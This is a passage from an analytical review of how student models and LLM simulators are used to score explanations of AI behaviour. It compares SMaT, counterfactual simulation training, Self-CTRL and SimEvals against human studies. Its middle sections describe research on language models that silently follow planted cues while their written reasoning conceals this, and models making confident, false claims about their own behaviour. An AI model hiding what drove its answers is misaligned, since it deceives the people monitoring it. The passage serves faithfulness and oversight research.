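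The results on the other two tasks are much less impressive. On images, SMaT's lead over the best fixed explainer was about half a point with the smaller samples and was gone at 9,000. On translation quality, gradient norm, which requires no training of the explainer, did about as well as SMaT with 4,200 and 8,400 examples. An earlier version of the paper by Fernandes and colleagues did not include gradient norm. Without it, the closest score to SMaT's at 4,200 examples would have been 0.819, from all-layer attention. Fernandes and colleagues attribute gradient norm's narrow win at 8,400 to luck in which examples the students received, and the five runs varied enough for that to be possible.

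The film-review teacher was right on 91% of the students' test reviews, so a student could agree with it on 92.56% of them while sharing as few as about 17% of its errors. Explanations that point to words useful to any sentiment classifier could account for the entire rise in agreement from 83.4% to 91%.

### Looking right to people

Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether the learned explanations resemble the ones people would give. For film reviews, they compared the explanations with words that people had marked, using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SMaT scored 0.73, all-layer attention 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53. Using the human marks to pick the single best attention head gave 0.75, slightly more than SMaT scored without them. On translations containing errors, SMaT and gradient norm were nearly tied, at 0.66 and 0.67 for the source sentence and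 0.60 and 0.59 for the translation.

The images had no human marks, so three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how well they matched the volunteer's own reasons. SMaT came first, all-layer attention came second, and the two gradient methods tied for last. The researchers knew the volunteers, who were graduates or graduate students. The volunteers didn't know which method had produced each explanation, which limits the bias, but three people are too few to represent users in general. They also didn't see explanations from gradient norm, the strongest alternative to SMaT on translations.

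### Whether a higher score means a better explanation

Good explanations help students, but other things can help them too. So the conclusion of the argument for SMaT, that explanations that help students more must be better, doesn't follow. Fernandes and colleagues themselves advise caution about judging an explanation's quality by simulation alone.

None of the SMaT experiments measured faithfulness. The agreement with human marks is evidence of plausibility, and it may have the same cause as the high scores. Words like "dreadful" help a student learn to classify reviews, and people also mark them as reasons. Suppose the teacher had learned an odd rule, such as labeling any review that mentions a sequel as negative. An explainer that highlighted "dreadful" would look sensible and might still teach the student well on most reviews, but it would miss that rule. Researchers could train a teacher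 to follow a known rule of this kind and check whether SMaT's explanations reveal it.

Building the explanations from the teacher's attention doesn't make them faithful either. The formula averages raw scores over positions and heads before converting them into shares, so the result may be a pattern that no head in the teacher used.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other students. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and learned alongside the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues don't report freezing the learned explainer and using it to teach a new student of the same or a different architecture. The learned head weights might suit ELECTRA students in particular, much as attention explanations suited BERT students in the earlier comparison.

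It is also unclear which data the outer step used. In their published equations, Fernandes and colleagues define it over the test set, with the same symbol as in their definition of simulation accuracy. The film-review experiment also had a development set, which they may have used instead, but they don't specify this when describing the experiments. If the outer step did use the test set, the explainer learned from inputs that were later used to score it. This would probably inflate the score only slightly, since 48 head weights can't memorise thousands of answers.

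Even with a separate development set, the comparison would slightly favor SMaT. It learns from the teacher's outputs on the outer examples as well as on the student's 500 or 1,000 training examples, while the control student learns only from the training examples. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed explainer that uses heads chosen with the same outer examples.

### Training a language model's own reasoning

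*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied the idea to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The main teachers were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, and the students were LLM simulators. The teacher writes its own explanations, so this training changes the teacher, which SMaT does not do.

In the main experiments, each question has two answers and contains a cue, a hint that may sway the teacher. For example, one question asks what would happen to the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the question labels "four times as much" as correct, although the right answer is "twice as much". Before training, gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong answer and merely asserted that it was correct. The model would have answered correctly without the comment, but its reasoning gave no sign of this.

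The training repeats these steps:

1. The teacher answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. A simulator reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the question without the cue. A control simulator does the same without the reasoning.
3. If the first simulator is wrong, an untrained copy of the teacher rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator right.
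4. The teacher trains to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that led to wrong ones.

Whether a piece of reasoning counts as good depends only on the simulator that receives it, but its weight in training also depends on the control simulator. $F_R$ is 1 if the simulator with the reasoning is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $F_0$ is the same for the control simulator. Reasoning gets extra weight when it was helpful ($F_R-F_0=1$) or misleading ($F_R-F_0=-1$).

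After training, gpt-oss-120b worked out that the pull would double and noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", but still followed the comment and gave the wrong answer. A reader could now tell what it would have answered without the comment. Hase and Potts tried only to make models disclose that they were following cues, not to stop them from doing so.

Cues don't change most answers, so a simulator could get high accuracy by always predicting that the cue had no influence. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when it exists and how often it correctly reports none. With gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On pairs of sentences, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The control simulator's score barely changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

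Describing the simulation test in detail in Qwen3-235B's prompt raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

The next table shows how well the training carried over to new conditions, using the same score.

| Test | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset: school science | gpt-oss-20b | 55% | 90% |
| New dataset: everyday ethics | gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 64% |
| New dataset: medical exams | gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 72% |
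| New cues in favour of an answer | Qwen3-235B | 35% | 70% |
| Cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |

The last row is surprising because that model had trained on the same four cues. It learned its training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that this happened because language models have trouble with negation.

### Stating the answer to the next question

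The simulators may have had very little left to work out. When a cue has changed the teacher's answer, the rewriting instructions tell the model to argue strongly for the answer it gives without the cue, then say that it is switching because of the cue. The simulator only has to copy the first answer. When there are only two choices, "the cue changed my answer" is enough to identify the first answer without the argument for it.

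This is a kind of leakage, but it differs from the codes that Treviso and Martins worried about. The rewriter has access to the answer the teacher gives without the cue, but the trained model doesn't have that answer when it gets a new question. If it still states the answer correctly, it has correctly predicted its own behavior, which is useful to anyone monitoring the model.

The reasoning still may not describe how the model reached its answer. For every answer that a cue changed, the rewriting instructions require the same account, in which the model forms its own judgment and then defers. The cue may have swayed the untrained model in some other way. Training could have made the account true, because the model now writes out its own judgment before deferring. The simulation score is the same whether or not the account is true. Hase and Potts don't report a test with the stated answer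 removed, which would show whether the rest of the reasoning helps.

A variation on the experiment shows that the usefulness of an explanation depends heavily on the model having information about what will change. Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, so the model had to guess which cue would appear and describe in advance how it would affect the answer. If the model wrote about a comment marking the answer and the second question cited a professor, its reasoning did not help the simulator.

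Gains were also small when a language model wrote more varied second questions, such as ones asking for the least of something instead of the most. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence pairs and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On two other datasets, about everyday ethics and law, the simulator and the control simulator both improved, because the teacher's answers had become more consistent and so were easier to predict with or without the reasoning. On a fifth dataset, of general knowledge questions, neither simulator improved.

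Without the control simulator, the ethics and law results would have looked like improvements in the explanations. The reward can also train the teacher to follow cues, because it gives more weight to the cases where reasoning can be helpful. These are the cases where the control simulator is wrong, and in most of them a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

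### Explanations fitted to one simulator

A model trained against one simulator might learn phrases that work only on that simulator. Hase and Potts found that training with rewritten reasoning worked with every simulator they tried. Reinforcement learning without rewriting gave weak results with most simulators and worked best when the simulator reasoned step by step. It also lengthened the explanations from an average of 137 words to 187 and did worse on new cues (about 67%, against 81% with rewriting). But they describe no experiment that used one simulator for the reward and a different one for the scoring.

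In one *Self-CTRL* experiment, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a formula instead of a simulator. They taught a language model to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half the coins, the model also learned to state the probability. They then used 40 of the remaining coins to reward it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On the last 10 coins, the match between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The rewarded model's stated probabilities also matched the true ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.63.

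In the second experiment, the explanation was a short rule about which requests the model would refuse. The model judged whether its own responses fitted the rule, playing several jurors with different ethical views. A separate auditor model then used the rules to predict refusals, and its score rose from 36% to 92%. This is better evidence than the model's own judgments, since the auditor had no part in the training. A comparison against simple guesses would make it stronger. If the model complied with 92% of requests, for example, the rule "I answer everything" would predict its behavior just as well.

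Pres and colleagues also ran the training in reverse, changing the model's behavior to fit its rules. The model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. This may well be worth doing for safety, but it improves the match by changing the model, so a higher score afterward doesn't mean the model has become better at describing itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the clearest warning against relying on one simulator. It covers explanations of mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. The teachers were two Qwen models, and the five simulators ranged from Gemma-3-12B, a small model, to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Before the teachers were trained to explain themselves, their explanations didn't help the simulators. After training, the explanations improved the weak simulators' predictions but made the strong simulators' predictions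 worse. The trained teachers made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these claims were often wrong. An experimenter using only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked.

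## Whether student scores predict how people do

Weak and strong student models can disagree about whether an explanation helps, so neither can safely stand in for people without being compared with them directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a student model to estimate how useful explanations are to people, and justifies this by an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and human evaluations. Direct comparisons provide much weaker support for such a correlation than this phrase implies.

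Agreement between student models and people could mean three things. The strongest is that both match the teacher equally often. A weaker claim is that explanations rank in the same order for both, even if people score much lower. The weakest is that students can screen out explanations, so one that doesn't help students won't help people either, but one that does help students may or may not help people.

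Suppose student models gain 10 points from explanation A, 5 from B and nothing from C, while people gain 3 points from B and nothing from A or C. The two sets of gains differ in size and order, but screening explanations with students still works here, because it would reject only C, which doesn't help people either. Screening would fail if even a single explanation helped people but not students.

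### The screening argument

The argument for screening explanations with student models is that a student can train on thousands of examples without getting tired and can pick up very slight regularities. It would therefore find any useful information the explanations contained about the teacher, so if it finds none, there is none for a person to find.

This assumes that the student can learn from the explanations, which isn't always true. The GNES students of Teufel and colleagues hardly benefited from explanations that were correct by construction, and Pruthi and colleagues found that students trained with multitask learning gained almost nothing from phrase pairings made by people.

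A student may also gain nothing from the explanations because it has enough examples to learn without them, as happened with 16,000 examples in the question-answering experiment. A person will see a few dozen at most, so that student would be the wrong one to use for predicting whether the explanations help people.

The argument also assumes that people can't get more out of an explanation than the student can, but people have background knowledge that a small network lacks. Suppose a classifier favours reviews that mention famous directors, and an explanation highlights "Kubrick". A film enthusiast might guess that "Bergman" has the same effect, while a BiLSTM trained from scratch would learn only about "Kubrick". A large language model would recognise both names, but it may already do the task so well that it hardly uses the explanation.

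Student models can also pick up on patterns that people miss, as happened when Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a student together on pairs of sentences. This is a problem for ranking explanations but not for screening them, because passing a screen isn't meant to show that an explanation works for people.

### Thirty crowdworkers

Pruthi and colleagues tested three kinds of highlight on people: attention, which had taught their student models best; LIME, which had taught them little; and random highlights as a control. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, one for each kind. Each worker saw 60 film reviews. For 40, they could study the teacher's output and the highlights, and for the other 20 they had to predict the output without highlights. The teacher was wrong on half the reviews.

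Workers who had studied random highlights matched the teacher 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for random against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME and 0.87 for attention against LIME).

The study was too small to show whether random highlights are best for people. If each group had 10 workers and the p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the margins of error on the differences between groups were roughly 8 to 15 points. Among BERT-base students, attention beat LIME by 2.6 points. The study had almost no chance of detecting a difference that small in people's scores, and a reliable test would need around 400 workers in each group. A study of this size could easily have produced the same results whether people rank the explanations as the students did or in the opposite order.

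The students and the workers also took different tests. The students learned from at least 1,000 reviews, and the teacher was wrong on only about 6.5% of its test set. The workers learned from 40 reviews, and nobody trained students on that few. Fernandes and colleagues found that last-layer attention slightly lowered their students' accuracy with 500 reviews, so students with 40 might not have benefited from attention. Training students on the workers' 40 reviews and testing them on the same 20 would remove both differences and take very little compute.

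Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to understand a model from a few fixed examples. They suggest letting people query the model with their own inputs. A worker who thought the word "predictable" made the classifier label a review negative could then delete the word and see whether the output changed.

### Agents built to match a human study

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, designed the student to fit the human study. In their method, SimEvals, the experimenter decides what participants will see and what question they will answer. The experimenter then trains a model, called an agent, on the same information and the correct answers, and tests it on new questions. Each kind of explanation gets a separate agent, and the experimenter compares the agents' accuracy.

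These agents are students in a loose sense, because the question they answer need not be about the teacher's output. They also see the explanations at test time, unlike the students in Pruthi and colleagues' work.

The researchers tried three uses of explanations:

- In forward simulation, the agent predicts a model's output on a record from US census data. The human results come from Hase and Bansal's study.
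- In counterfactual reasoning, the agent sees the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, and has to say whether the predicted price would rise if the piece were longer.
- In the data-bug task, the agent decides whether a model learned from faulty data, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers for each of the second and third uses, 20 for each kind of explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it.

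Besides LIME, they tested three other methods. Anchors gives a few conditions on the input that are usually enough to determine the model's prediction. SHAP gives each feature a score, and together the scores account for the model's output. A GAM (generalised additive model) makes its own predictions by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, and these contributions serve as its explanation. The GAM explanations therefore describe a different model from the others, which complicates the comparison.

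The table shows accuracy. "Less data" means 16 training examples for the first two uses and 10 census records per question for the data bugs. "More data" means 1,000 in each case. The crowdworkers in the data-bug study saw plots of 1,000 records.

| Use | Explanation | Agent, less data | Agent, more data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
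| | None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

With more data, the agents beat people by 12 to 36 points in every row, so the two are clearly not equally accurate. Chen and colleagues claim only that when the agents' accuracy differs greatly between two explanations, people's does too.

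The two new studies support this. On the furniture questions, LIME was far ahead for both agents and people, and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant for people. On the data bugs, SHAP and GAM were far ahead for both, while LIME was not significantly better for people than the model's predictions alone. Because the best methods changed between the two tasks in the same way for agents and people, the agreement can't come only from people finding one method easier to read in general.

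The furniture task shows why it matters so much what an explanation is used for. LIME estimates how small changes to the item would change its predicted price, so a positive score for length nearly always means a longer item would cost more. SHAP compares the item with an average one. Suppose the price peaks at a length of 12 and the item's length is 12.5. Its length makes it more expensive than average, so SHAP gives length a positive score, but a longer item would be cheaper.

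### Large gaps and small ones

Only large gaps in the agents' scores carry over to people. On the furniture questions, the agents with 1,000 examples scored highest with LIME, followed by SHAP, GAM and no explanation. People also scored highest with LIME, but the other three came in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0. The agents with 16 examples happened to produce the same order as people, for a τ of 1. People's scores with SHAP, GAM and no explanation didn't differ significantly, so both values of τ mostly reflect noise. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between agents.

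An agent's poor score can also fail to show that an explanation might mislead people. Crowdworkers with SHAP answered 41.4% of the furniture questions correctly, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so they seem to have done worse than guessing. The agents with SHAP scored slightly above 50%. In a pilot study, many participants thought a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The researchers shortened the instructions to discourage this, but some crowdworkers may have made the same mistake. SHAP may also have done no harm, since the difference from crowdworkers without explanations wasn't significant.

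In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal found a significant gain over no explanation for LIME (p = 0.014) but not for Anchors (p = 0.234). They didn't test LIME against Anchors, so the evidence that LIME helps more is weaker than it looks.

The agents also saw the explanation of the output they had to predict, while Hase and Bansal's participants had seen only explanations of earlier examples. LIME's explanation included the output of the simple model that LIME fits to imitate the teacher, which nearly reveals the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only LIME's feature weights, accuracy with 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%. This was below the 89.2% for Anchors, though the gap between the two methods was within the margin of error. LIME's clear lead among the agents therefore depended partly on information that the participants didn't have when making their predictions.

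SHAP scored 99.3% in the same test with 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be promising for people too. But the agent could get this result by adding up the feature scores, since their sum is the model's output. To do the same, a person would have to add roughly a dozen numbers for every prediction.

Leakage of this kind doesn't affect the other two uses, because the agents in those already had the model's output and the question was about something else.

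### How well the screen worked

Based on the agents' results, an experimenter would have rejected SHAP and GAM for the furniture questions and LIME for the data bugs. All three rejections would have been right, in that none of these explanations significantly helped people.

An experiment with images also gives some evidence that student scores predict how people do. Chen and colleagues trained agents to detect whether an image classifier had learned from dog photographs labeled with the wrong breed. Agents given heat maps of the important pixels scored 50% to 65%, while agents given the classifier's predicted breed scored over 95%. In an earlier study of the same task, people also relied on the predicted breed rather than the heat maps.

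This is encouraging, but four correct rejections out of four are compatible with a screen that is wrong about half the time.

In one of the additional experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network in the furniture task with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. With 16 examples, about as many as the crowdworkers practised on, this agent scored 48% with every explanation, including LIME, the only one that helped people. An experimenter who relied on that result would have wrongly rejected LIME. With 64 examples, the same agent scored 99.6% with LIME. Sixteen examples were probably too few for the trees to learn anything, since their score was the same whatever the explanation.

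Chen and colleagues see agents as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human study. Agents have no cognitive biases, aren't affected by a confusing layout, and cope much better with complexity. In the pilot studies, participants struggled when the items had three or more features, so the final version used only height and length. If an explanation had 50 scores, a good result from an agent would be much weaker evidence that people could use it. The researchers also acknowledge that people still learn better than models from some kinds of data. With such data, an agent could fail to benefit from an explanation that would help people.

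The researchers also tested the unpromising explanations on people. This matters because testing only the explanations that pass the screen would not show whether the screen had rejected a good one.

### People and language models on the same questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth gave people and LLM simulators the same kind of counterfactual test. In the human study, the teacher, GPT-4, answered general yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, partly because the two have different shapes and weights. Participants then predicted what GPT-4 would say if someone modified the Oscars to meet the specifications for bowling pins.

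The participants were 28 volunteers, all university students or doctoral researchers, and most used language models often. They made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, this increase could well be due to chance, and seeing the questions a second time may also have changed some answers. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

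The simulators appeared to gain far more than the people, but much of their gain came from declining to answer less often. The people always had to guess, while the simulators could decline, which counted as a wrong prediction. Averaged over explanations from three teachers, GPT-3.5-turbo gained about 30 points and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 15.

The published figures allow a rough correction for declined questions. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 85% of the questions, compared with 52% without them, and its accuracy rose from 44% to 74%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 81%, a gain of 13 points instead of 30. The same correction reduces GPT-4.1's gain on these explanations from 16 points to about 7. Both corrected gains are still larger than the 2 points that people gained, but by much less.

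People and simulators also often disagreed about individual questions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer as the participants 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For GPT-4.1, agreement averaged about 57% across the seven types of follow-up question in both phases. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. Agreement varied greatly by type. GPT-3.5-turbo matched people on 82% of follow-ups that added background facts, but on only 30% of those that reversed an assumption, as the bowling question did.

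The study can't show whether people and simulators rank explanations alike. The simulators gained almost equally from step-by-step reasoning and from reasons given afterwards, and Hong and Roth don't report people's results for the two separately.

The participants also wrote how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also answered the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger. Simulation accuracy reflects the wrong prediction but not the added confidence, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a model.

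### Repeating a user study with language models

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a published human study with seven language models as the participants. In the original study, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, an app judged either whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some participants read causal explanations, which state what led to the app's decision, and others read counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for another decision. The participants rated the explanations of 16 decisions, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations and stated their confidence.

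This resembles train-only access, although it tests a simple rule rather than a neural network. The study looked at three possible effects (the familiarity of the subject, the type of explanation, and their interaction) on helpfulness ratings, predictions and confidence, which makes nine statistical results to reproduce.

The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, each reproduced six of the nine results. All the models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Qwen 2 72B reproduced every result about predictions, but its accuracy still differed from people's, especially for the chemicals. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues therefore distinguish general alignment, where models and people lead to the same conclusions, from absolute alignment, where they give similar answers.

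Six out of nine is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that showed no effects at all would match every result where people showed none. The figure also comes from the best of several models. Averaging several runs of a model improved its agreement with people in 11 of 14 comparisons, and giving it a memory of earlier cases generally helped too. Model size didn't reliably predict agreement, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agreed with people better than the 70-billion-parameter version did. An experimenter without human results wouldn't know which model or settings to choose.

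Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data. Their comparison also provides no evidence about screening, because every participant received an explanation. Even if causal explanations led to worse predictions than counterfactual ones, they might still have been better than no explanation.

### Which claims hold for which explanations

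No comparison supports equal accuracy for any format. The evidence for the other two claims depends on the format.

The evidence that student scores predict how people do is best for feature scores on tables of data, where the agents identified the explanations that helped people a lot and correctly rejected several that didn't help. This supports using student models to screen explanations and rank them roughly, but mainly when people can see the explanations during the test, because participants in the two new studies had to learn how to read a score or plot that was in front of them.

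Most experiments with trained student models use explanations that highlight words in text. For this format, the main direct comparison of student and human rankings is the study of 30 crowdworkers, which doesn't settle whether the two agree. The ranking of attention, integrated gradients and LIME by how well they teach student models may or may not hold for people.

The evidence on written explanations is mixed. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped simulators but helped people little or not at all. In one study of two similar formats, causal and counterfactual explanations, simulators and people partly agreed on the ranking. Mills and colleagues found no clear benefit for either GPT-4 or ten people. This fits the screening claim, but it would be equally likely if both tests were too insensitive to detect a benefit. None of these studies compared students with people on concept explanations.

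The best evidence for screening explanations with student models comes from small networks trained on hundreds of explained examples, and it may not apply to LLM simulators. If a simulator can mostly solve the task without explanations, the explanations that people need could get low scores.

An experimenter who screens explanations with student models can reduce the risk of wrong rejections by including an explanation known to be informative. If a student can't learn from that one, its scores on the others are weak evidence of their quality. It also helps to use several kinds of student and to give them about as many examples as people will see. Testing a few of the rejected explanations on people would then give an estimate of how often the screen's rejections are wrong.
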